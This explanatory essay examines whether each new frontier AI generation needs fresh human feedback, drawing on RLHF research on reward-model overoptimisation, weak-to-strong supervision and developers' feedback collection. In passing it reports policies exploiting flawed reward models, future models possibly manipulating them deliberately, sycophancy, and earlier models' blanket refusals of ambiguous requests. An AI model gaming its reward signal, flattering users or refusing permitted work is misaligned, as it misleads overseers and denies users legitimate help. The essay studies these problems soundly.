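# Whether each new generation of frontier AI models needs fresh human feedback to be aligned

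## What it means to align a new generation of models

Developers train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer shapes how this network, now called the base model, behaves. Alignment, in the modest sense used here, means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend, within stated limits. The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.

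Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and only a few organisations can afford to train them. A new generation begins when one of these organisations replaces its flagship model with a successor, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. The successor usually rests on a new or much extended pretraining run, but the increase in training compute varies. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's usual increase at around a hundredfold for each whole-number GPT, with GPT-5 as the exception.

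One view of the industry is that developers align each of these few flagship models with newly collected human feedback, and the many smaller models built on them inherit that alignment. Testing this view requires knowing roughly how a model is trained, from raw text to release.

### From raw text to an assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2026), uses the prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking" to show how two answers can differ in tone. The same prompt can illustrate the whole alignment process.

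A base model has only learnt to continue text, so it would probably treat the plea as the opening of something like a forum post and write the next few lines. Lambert gives a real example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, treated the line as a question and replied in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his presidency.

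To instil that habit, the developer trains the base model on example conversations with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning or instruction fine-tuning. In the early recipes, people wrote these examples. For the nervous speaker, a writer might draft a short reply with practical advice. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists entirely of questions and answers.

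Next, the developer has the fine-tuned model write several answers to one prompt and asks people to choose between them. In Lambert's example, one answer tells the speaker to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and a choice of one or two points to get across, and then recommends rest. If a rater prefers the warmer answer, the developer records the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice. A large collection of such records is called preference data. Lambert notes in the book's chapter on the subject that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which helps explain why the method works. Each record shows only that the rater thought one answer was better than the other, not that it was correct, and both answers came from a particular model with its own typical phrasing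 and errors.

Raters cannot keep up with the number of answers a model writes during training, so the developer trains another model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model, usually a fine-tuned copy of the question-answering model, takes any prompt and answer and returns a single number. It should score the warm reply above the blunt one and, if it has generalised, rank replies similarly for a prompt about a driving test that no rater saw.

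Next, during reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, developers have to limit the optimisation. If they optimise too far, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

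Lambert credits the three-stage recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers have since added another kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether the model solved a maths or coding problem, so the score does not depend on raters' preferences. This stage took 147,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made the approach famous, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. The stage's share of training compute has grown quickly, and according to Lambert, single experimental runs in 2026 can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. No program can check whether a reply calms a nervous speaker, though, so developers still need some source of preferences for that part of a model's behaviour.

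### The claim, taken apart

Fresh human feedback means judgments, written tasks or grading criteria that people newly make for the model in training. The claim that a few frontier models need it at every generation, and that the rest of the field can live off the result, rests on four premises:

1. Feedback that people gave on one generation fits the next one poorly.
2. Neither an older model nor any other weak supervisor can fully replace people.
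3. Desired behaviour does not pass to the next generation by itself.
4. Smaller models can inherit desired behaviour from large ones, so only a few models need new human input.

The premise about replacing people depends on the word "fully". Developers already train on a great deal of model-generated data, and the synthetic data chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that leading models need it to reach their best performance. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the newest models came from people and how much from AI judges. People outside the companies would therefore find it hard to test a premise that humans are still the main source. The weaker premise, that people still contribute something nothing else supplies, is easier to examine.

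The last two premises are also in some tension, because they require behaviour to pass poorly from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but well from GPT-5 to a small model. Developers make a derivative model either by starting from a larger model's parameters or by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. In early 2023 several open projects, including Alpaca and Vicuna, fine-tuned Meta's original LLaMA on a limited number of human examples and a larger number of model-written ones, and users found the resulting behaviour similar to ChatGPT's. Lambert says that the benchmark then was "fully vibes", so the models may have been less similar to ChatGPT than they seemed.

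A developer can also distil upwards, by training a new flagship on its predecessor's answers. If behaviour passes down more readily than up, that must be because a small model imitating a better one can learn something from every example, while a large model imitating a worse one may pick up its mistakes.

### Running the training again, asking people again

People who argue about whether alignment has to be "redone" for each model often mean different things by it. Some mean running the training again, and others mean collecting new human feedback.

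Nobody disputes that a newly pretrained model has to go through post-training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the base version of GPT-4 "does not readily follow instructions". A network that OpenAI pretrains from scratch starts without the parameter changes that post-training made to the company's earlier models. A developer can also redo post-training without repeating pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI released a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, in the autumn of 2024 and later released a second version with new post-training and most of the pretraining unchanged. Its average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, according to Lambert.

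The dispute is over whether people must supply anything new when alignment training is rerun for a new model. OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with whatever they said. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the launch on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI as saying that it scored the model's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This was training run again for a new model, but it may have needed almost no new human input. Human graders could have produced the scores, but so could another model given a short written definition of sycophancy.

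Some researchers have argued that alignment needs hardly any human input. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, a 2023 paper that Lambert discusses, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis": a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with users, so a fairly small set of examples should be enough. If so, collecting new human feedback for each generation would cost very little. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but thinks the hypothesis is the wrong lesson to draw. Gains on chat-style evaluations do not always carry over to harder ones, and reinforcement learning on some maths problems alone can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests, which is more than a change of format.

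That rebuttal is mostly about capability. It shows that post-training does a lot, and much of its effect on capability requires only problems with checkable answers. It is a separate question how much human judgment is needed to shape a new model's manners, refusals and honesty. The LIMA argument could be wrong about reasoning and still be partly right about the other three.

### The question as OpenAI put it in 2023

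Burns and colleagues belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up that year to work on aligning systems smarter than people. They wanted to know how well a strong model performs when it is trained on labels from a weaker one. Their interest was partly practical. They wrote that it would be convenient to be able to align GPT-4 "with only GPT-3-level supervision", and remarked in an appendix that doing so "without any humans involved at all" would make alignment simpler and cheaper. The equivalent question for the next generation is whether GPT-4-level supervision would be enough for GPT-5.

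Burns set a higher bar in a talk also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, given the week the paper came out, saying that matching GPT-4's existing alignment with only GPT-2 and "no human at all" would be "a huge milestone". A few months later, in *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a presentation to OpenAI's developer forum, Burns and Izmailov (2024) described such a chain, in which researchers align GPT-2, use it to align GPT-3, use that to align GPT-3.5, and so on up to GPT-4 and beyond. People would then be needed only at the first step. This was an aspiration, and OpenAI had conceded in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), its announcement of the paper, that the team's best method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", which is the closest to real alignment work.

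The small models in the paper's experiments stood in for humans, who will one day be weaker than the models they supervise, so the paper's main purpose was not to do without people. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a companion essay from the same team, states that "eventually we want to use supervision from humans". The experimenters also trained their weak supervisors on correct labels before using them to train stronger models, and for the ChatGPT data those labels were human preferences. Using an older model as a judge largely reuses earlier human feedback. Even a complete success would therefore have shown that old human input can be enough to align a new model, not that a new model needs no human input.

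### What a developer could carry over

A judge is only one of the things that might survive the change of generation.

- Preference data: the stored comparisons, on which a developer can train a new reward model. Example answers that people wrote for supervised fine-tuning are a separate stock and probably keep better. Lambert holds that comparisons should come from the current family of models, while admitting that this need is "not well documented", and that example answers are free of the restriction because they go straight on top of a base model.
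- A reward model or AI judge: the old scorer itself, or an older model that grades the new one's answers. It spares the developer from hiring raters and brings along whatever it gets wrong.
- Written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, which state how a model should behave. They do not depend on any particular model's answers, but a developer still has to turn them into scores or examples.
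- The training method: the order of the steps, the code, and the experience of how hard to push.
- The behaviour itself, if the new model learns from the old one's answers or starts from its parameters.

OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the safety document for the release, explains that large language models have traditionally learnt either to help as much as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether the safety policy allows the prompt. OpenAI found this brittle when a user's intent is unclear, and poorly suited to subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may not. For GPT-5, it switched to an approach it calls safe completions.

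Suppose a user asks how a certain virus spreads and gives no reason for asking. Under a policy that called for refusal, a rater would have preferred a refusal to a careful general explanation. Under the new approach, the explanation should score higher. Training GPT-5 on the old ratings would have pushed it toward refusing on that prompt, which is the behaviour OpenAI was trying to get rid of, and so would training it with a reward model or AI judge fitted to those ratings. OpenAI needed to amend the written policy, but it could keep the same method of sampling answers, scoring them and reinforcing the better ones.

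People had to decide that refusal was the wrong target, and a new rule for grading answers counts as fresh human feedback even if a model does all the grading. Whether people also had to compare pairs of GPT-5's answers depends on how badly the old comparisons fit the new model on the many prompts where the policy had not changed.

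## Why human feedback collected on one model fits the next one poorly

Each record in a preference dataset compares two particular answers. A reward model trained on these comparisons has to score anything a model might write, and its scores become less reliable as answers become less like the ones raters compared. Reinforcement learning moves a model's answers away from those examples, and replacing the model with a new one presumably does the same. Researchers have measured the effect of reinforcement learning in some detail, but they mostly infer the effect of a new model generation from those measurements.

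### From comparisons to a training signal

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and predicts the outcome of pairwise contests. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 95% if A leads by three. In training, the developer adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under the model. For the nervous speaker in the previous section, that means raising the warm reply's score relative to the blunt one's.

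The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. A score has meaning only in comparison with other answers. If raters never saw answers of a certain kind, the reward model scores them by extrapolating from whatever separated preferred answers from rejected ones in the comparisons raters did make.

The developer then trains the language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, to earn high scores without drifting too far. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity to maximise for a prompt x and an answer y as

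r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ]

Here π is the policy's current probability of writing answer y, π₀ is that probability before reinforcement learning began, and β is a weight the developer chooses. If training has made an answer much more likely, the logarithm is large and the answer loses some of its reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is measured in nats and is zero if the policy has not changed.

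Developers need this constraint because the raters compared answers from the starting policy. As training changes the policy, it produces answers that the starting policy would rarely have written, and the reward model has to score them without having been trained on anything similar. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates this with length. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model will favour length in general, and training will keep lengthening answers after the extra words have stopped helping. The paper reports that this happened in practice, with trained models giving very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

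A new model may have the same problem before its reinforcement learning starts. Wolf and colleagues mention that Anthropic, in its early RLHF work, found that reward models were poorly calibrated on high-scoring answers and attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between such answers. If the new model is better than the old one, many of its ordinary answers will probably score in that range. For example, if raters of the old model mostly chose between a reply with a factual error and one without, a reward model fitted to their choices might penalise errors well but be almost useless for ranking two correct replies from the new model.

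### How far a developer can push a reward model

Gao and colleagues studied how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the true quality of its answers falls. Measuring this with human raters would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so they used a simulated judge. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. This gave them a stand-in for true quality, which real developers cannot easily measure.

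They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's parameters stay as they are, and the KL divergence follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed simple curves:

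- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the improvement.

On the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the policy has gained 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. The gain in quality peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls to 1.6 by d = 8 and reaches zero at d = 10, beyond which the policy is worse than before training. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when to stop. If a better reward model halves b to 0.05, the peak moves to d = 10 and the maximum gain doubles to 5.

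The numbers in this example are only illustrative, since reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would mean choosing among roughly 200 billion answers. The largest run in the study used n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which puts d near 3.2. That run was still a proper test of the curve, because the team had chosen the curve's shape using only data up to n = 1,000.

Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the constant a could stay fixed while only b varied with size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size scored little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

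In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but did not measurably raise its gold score. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can keep a developer from optimizing too far against an ill-fitting reward model, but it cannot make the reward model fit better.

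The gold judge also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it is simulated and gives consistent verdicts. People sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, and the study leaves out that source of error.

### A larger policy under the same reward model

If old feedback fits a more capable model badly, a larger policy should exploit a given reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues tested this briefly with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They trained both against a 12-million-parameter reward model and saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

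The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from the training. But both policies reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The paper calls this counterintuitive and tentatively suggests that a larger policy may only be better at imitating the human-written examples that both policies had trained on beforehand.

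So optimizing a stronger model did not make the reward model unreliable any faster. This is the study's most direct test of the premise, and it goes against the strong version, that greater capability by itself makes old feedback a poor fit. It is compatible with a milder version, because the larger policy benefited less from the same kind of signal.

The policy-size result is limited evidence because it compares only two policies. Both came from the GPT-3 series and had learnt from the same demonstrations, so their answers may have been more alike than those of two successive flagships with different pretraining. Neither was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues think that future systems could do this, and that their curves might then no longer hold. Wolf and colleagues cite the result to justify experimenting with a very small policy, so any weakness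 in it also affects their work.

### Collecting feedback in rounds

The usual remedy is to go back to the raters. The developer trains the policy for a while, has people compare its new answers, updates the reward model and continues. Llama 2's developers, for example, collected preferences in 14 stages. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning curve implies for this practice. If the constants stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by

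b · d · log k

With b = 0.1 and d = 5, going from one round to two adds about 0.35, as does going from two to four or from four to eight. Each extra round therefore adds less than the one before. Fresh rounds do not reduce the part of the error contained in a, which comes from noise in the reward model's scores. The paper does not test the formula's assumptions, and it predicts that the formula will fail when rounds become very short.

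Wolf and colleagues then ran four rounds, again with a simulated judge, this time a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million, all very small by current standards. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the judge chose between the answers, and the team trained a new reward model and then a policy against it. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

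They compared three ways of using the accumulated preferences: only the newest batch, all batches pooled, or a mixture of old and new batches kept to the size of one batch. Every round of reinforcement learning in the comparison started from the original fine-tuned policy.

After one round, the policy's gold score collapsed at high KL divergence, turning negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, all three methods prevented the collapse, including the newest-only method. Its reward model was trained on the same number of comparisons as the first-round model, but a newer policy wrote the answers. This is probably the study's clearest evidence that feedback on a model's current answers is more useful than feedback on its earlier ones, although the newest-only runs had four seeds instead of eight.

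Pooling did best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. But in the fourth round the pooled set is four times as large as the newest batch, and the fixed-size mixture beat the newest batch only slightly. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from having more data.

Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method. When the team started each round from the previous round's policy instead of resetting it, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, even though new feedback had repaired the reward model. The policy's average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

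The reset may also explain why old comparisons stayed useful. Each new run started from the model that had produced the first batch of answers, and its answers then became more like those in later batches. A newly pretrained model would start out giving different answers, and the study did not include one.

### Whose answers, and whose reward model

Researchers call feedback "on-policy" if it concerns the answers of the model in training. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the most recent version of the policy. For preference data, it has the looser meaning that Lambert recommends, which is answers from the current family of models. He reasons that each model has its own writing patterns, so comparisons of answers from a closely related model are more reliable for the kinds of answers that optimisation will focus on.

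As evidence he cites *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper he co-wrote. It introduces a test set for reward models and uses 17 of them to train a policy. The policy was the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which averaged 54.1 across nine standard tests before reinforcement learning. The table leaves out three poorly performing reward models that the team had deliberately trained on flipped labels.

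| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Score when picking the best of 16 answers | Policy's score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the policy's own family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on the policy's own family, with training prompts from a different collection | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

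The two columns of downstream results average over somewhat different tests, so the numbers are best compared down each column.

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the best benchmark scores and were the best at picking one answer out of 16. But they were the worst training targets, and training against one of them improved the policy by less than half a point. The 16 answers all came from the untrained policy, so these reward models could judge its answers well before training. They did poorly only once training began to change the policy, as one would expect from the overoptimisation experiments.

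The mismatch was also small. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu policy were built from the same base model and differ only in post-training. If that difference alone can lower scores by four or five points, a reward model from an earlier generation, whose pretraining also differs, may do even worse. Malik and colleagues did not test this. They used only reward models that share the policy's tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, because mixing tokenisers is complicated to implement.

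The experiment is less informative about old preference data. Malik and colleagues call a reward model "on-policy" when it is built on the same model as the policy, whereas Lambert's chapter uses the term for preference data in which raters compared the policy's own answers. The team trained one reward model on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and several on Tülu, all with the same roughly 270,000 comparisons. The Llama-based one brought the policy to 56.4 and the Tülu-based ones to between 59.5 and 60.7. Because the comparisons were identical, the lower result came from the model underlying the reward model.

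That collection drew on answers from a wide range of models, including the Tülu policy itself, and GPT-4o, not people, chose the winners. Even so, it gives a developer a reason to keep the stored comparisons and discard the old reward model. Malik and colleagues similarly advise anyone choosing an off-the-shelf reward model to copy the recipe of a good one and use it to train a reward model within their own setup.

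In one study of eight models' answers to 977 prompts, reward models tended to rank answers from the model family they were built on higher than other reward models did. The bias was small but statistically significant. A reward model built on last year's flagship might therefore push the next flagship towards the older one's style, though the study did not test for this effect across generations.

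### Stopping when quality starts to fall

A developer could ask for new feedback only when the old feedback has stopped working, instead of fixing the number of rounds in advance. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this on two tasks without checkable answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, commenting on and scoring each piece.

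Training directly on the expert's scores set the ceiling. It took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans. Training with an unassisted copy of the small model as the grader recovered 8% of the gain for the stories and 39% for the research plans before quality began to fall, which happened within a few hundred training steps.

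In one version of their method, the researchers changed the proxy grader's instructions but not the grader itself. Every 50 steps, they used about 100 expert gradings to check whether quality had dropped by more than a standard deviation. If it had, they stopped training, gathered new comments on the current answers and used them to rewrite the instructions. Most of the expert's effort went into detecting when quality began to fall and choosing between candidate sets of instructions. The method recovered up to 35% of the possible gain for Qwen with about 50 times fewer expert gradings. For Haiku it also recovered about 35%, no better than the unassisted grader. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first set of instructions.

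Fine-tuning the proxy grader on the expert's comments worked much better. Because a fine-tuned grader lasted longer, Ye and Benton refreshed it at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps instead of waiting for quality to fall. Qwen recovered about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings, and all of it with three times fewer. Haiku recovered all of it with ten times fewer.

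The written comments mattered a great deal. When Qwen's grader received only the expert's numerical scores, each refresh brought it back into line with the expert, but overoptimisation set in within 200 steps every time. A rating or a choice between two answers contains much less information than an explanation, and preference datasets consist mostly of such choices. Some of the poor fit of old feedback may therefore come from its format rather than its age.

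Like human raters of today's models, the expert was better at the task than the model it supervised, so the results are weak evidence about models that outperform their raters. Ye and Benton ran only one or two seeds per method and used no human graders.

### Old data plus a top-up

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that feedback on the previous generation remains useful, so a new model needs only some additional feedback. A developer might pool the old comparisons, train a new reward model on them, and then pay for a modest amount of new data where the fit is poor.

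Experiments give considerable support to doubts about how much fresh feedback each new model needs. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, pooled data worked better than the newest batch alone, and replacing part of the newest batch with older comparisons did no harm. In every fine-tuning configuration that Ye and Benton describe, each refresh used half as many expert gradings as the initial stage. The lightest used 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 at each refresh, and still recovered about 80% of the possible gain.

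But adding more data of the same kind is a slow way to improve a reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much quality a developer can gain from M comparisons. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a comparison carries no information about any answer outside it. The developer can do no better than pick the best answer that appears in the data, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The gain is therefore at most proportional to

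√(min{log M, K})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. With too little data, loosening the leash achieves nothing useful, and with a short leash, more data achieves nothing.

On their formula, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 3.8 standard deviations in quality, if every answer is relevant to the prompt at hand. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the limit rises only to about 5.2. They tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With the smallest proxy and best-of-n sampling, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, against 57% for a straight line. Plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the finding that gains grow slowly with more data. The trend also held when label noise changed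 about a third of the labels.

The limit applies when the developer chooses the comparisons in advance, without looking at which answers the policy has learnt to exploit. Targeted collection might do better, but the paper leaves that for future work. The result counts against relying on an ever larger archive, but it does not show how much new feedback is needed. Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons gives one lower bound, but only for a reward model trained from scratch on the new data. Adding to an existing stock might take fewer.

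The sceptic's case is weakest on where the old data came from. In the experiments by Gao et al., Wolf et al. and Ye et al., the first batch of feedback concerned answers from the policy being trained or an earlier state of it, so the top-up extended data that already fitted the starting policy. A developer who reuses comparisons of GPT-4's answers to train GPT-5 lacks this advantage. The relevant test would be to train two reward models on the new base model, one with the predecessor's comparisons plus a top-up and one with the same total number of fresh comparisons, and then train a policy against each.

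## What human feedback each generation has received, and what it costs

No developer appears to have published such a test. A few have described the feedback they collected for a particular model and what they did with older data, and the fullest accounts date from 2022 to 2024. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) covers OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) covers an early Anthropic assistant, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers Meta's chat models.

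| Model | Example answers people wrote | Comparisons people made | Whose answers they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | for about 13,000 prompts | rankings of 4 to 9 answers for 33,000 prompts | mostly those of OpenAI's supervised fine-tuned models |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | none; a prompt with example dialogues took their place | about 162,000 | successive versions of a 52-billion-parameter model |
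| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | two variants of the model at its current stage |
| Llama 3 (2024) | small amounts, no count | percentages by category, no total | several models from the latest round |

### Collecting in rounds

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. It kept the group small so that researchers could work closely with them and answer their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 rankings would yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Comparing this directly with Llama 2's total would be misleading, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily and are less informative than the same number of separate choices.

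An earlier InstructGPT model contributed to the later one only by collecting prompts from customers. Contractors wrote the first prompts, because customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI then let customers try a model trained on some of the example answers, and took most of its later prompts from what they typed.

Anthropic's workers talked with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. They made the first 86,000 comparisons with a model that Anthropic had steered only with example dialogues. For the next 54,000, a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) picked the best of several candidate answers, usually 16, before the workers saw any. They made the last 22,000 with RLHF-trained models, which Anthropic replaced about once a week for about five weeks. Each time, Anthropic added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new preference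 models and a new policy.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test of fresh feedback with real people. It trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the opening stage and another on a same-sized mixture of about 15,000 from each of the three stages, keeping all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, which agrees with the simulated experiments in the previous section. The test is weaker evidence about new generations, because all three stages used versions of one 52-billion-parameter model. Anthropic also thought its workers had probably improved during the project, which may also have made the later comparisons better.

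Meta worked on a much larger scale. Its annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the current model, and marked which was better and by how much. The first weekly batch had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth had 249,356. The last three batches made up 45% of the total. A reward model becomes less accurate as the answers it scores change, so Touvron and colleagues collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning.

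Comparing answers became harder as the models improved. Over the 14 batches, annotators rated a growing share of Meta's pairs as nearly equal. Similarly, Anthropic's final preference model predicted workers' choices for 74% of pairs from the first stage, 70% from the middle stage and 67% from the last. A developer paying the same price per comparison therefore gets less information from a strong model's answers than from a weak one's. When Meta trained Llama 3, it discarded the pairs that annotators had rated nearly equal.

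Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training and collected new comparisons and examples in each. After choosing an answer, annotators could edit it or prompt the model to improve it, which gave Meta a ranking of three answers instead of two. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data available at the time and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 candidate answers as training examples. The final step was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of answers, without a reward model. For DPO, Meta relied mainly on the latest batches, because those answers were closer to what the model in training would write.

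### Whether anyone reused an earlier generation's data

None of these developers clearly reports training a flagship on comparisons of answers from its previous flagship. OpenAI and Anthropic were building the first models of their kind and had little to reuse. Meta says it trained Llama 3's reward model on all the data available at the time, but it is unclear whether that included the 1.4 million comparisons from Llama 2.

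Llama 2 is the nearest case, because Meta reused other organisations' data. Meta took about 1.5 million comparisons from seven public collections, including Anthropic's from 2022 and two from OpenAI, and relied on them at first, while its own annotators were starting. Touvron and colleagues held that the reward model was meant to judge Llama 2's answers, not those of any model. But they saw no harm from the borrowed data and kept it, partly in the hope that it would make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta also trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, about 44,000 judgments of another company's models.

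Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, had less success. Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that his former team there tried to reuse one model's preference data for another on a small paid contract and failed. He gives no details. Both results would make sense if older comparisons can supplement a large fresh set but not replace it, though one small failure is weak evidence for that.

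Meta also found that discarding old training examples can make a new model worse. Up to the third RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat, it trained each version only on the best answers from the one before. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. The problem went away after Meta began including the best answers from all earlier versions. A model had written those answers, so this is evidence about old training examples in general, not old human judgments.

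### The newest models

Outsiders do not seem to have comparable counts for GPT-5, the GPT-6 series or recent Claude models. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. OpenAI's explanation of safe completions in GPT-5 describes what kind of answer the company rewarded, but not how many people it asked.

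Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialist annotators, directly or through suppliers, even though they could have used the strongest models as judges. This is indirect evidence that the companies were still paying for human feedback in 2025, but outsiders cannot tell which models it went into or how much of it concerned conduct rather than physics or programming.

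Wang and colleagues say the developers of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, all leading open model families, use RLHF. Lambert reports that several newer Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-5, also learnt by distillation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2-Flash, separate groups trained specialist models that then taught the final model. If people's judgments shaped a specialist, some of their influence would reach the released model through distillation, and a count of the comparisons made for the release would miss it.

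NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is the best example of a recent collection of human feedback that is open to inspection. NVIDIA's suppliers recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions, work experience in software engineering for the code, and fluency in the language for the multilingual part. Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses and explained their judgment in a sentence or two. They were forbidden to use language models. NVIDIA then kept the three judgments that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. The final dataset has 40,476 pairs, up from 9,125 in the previous version.

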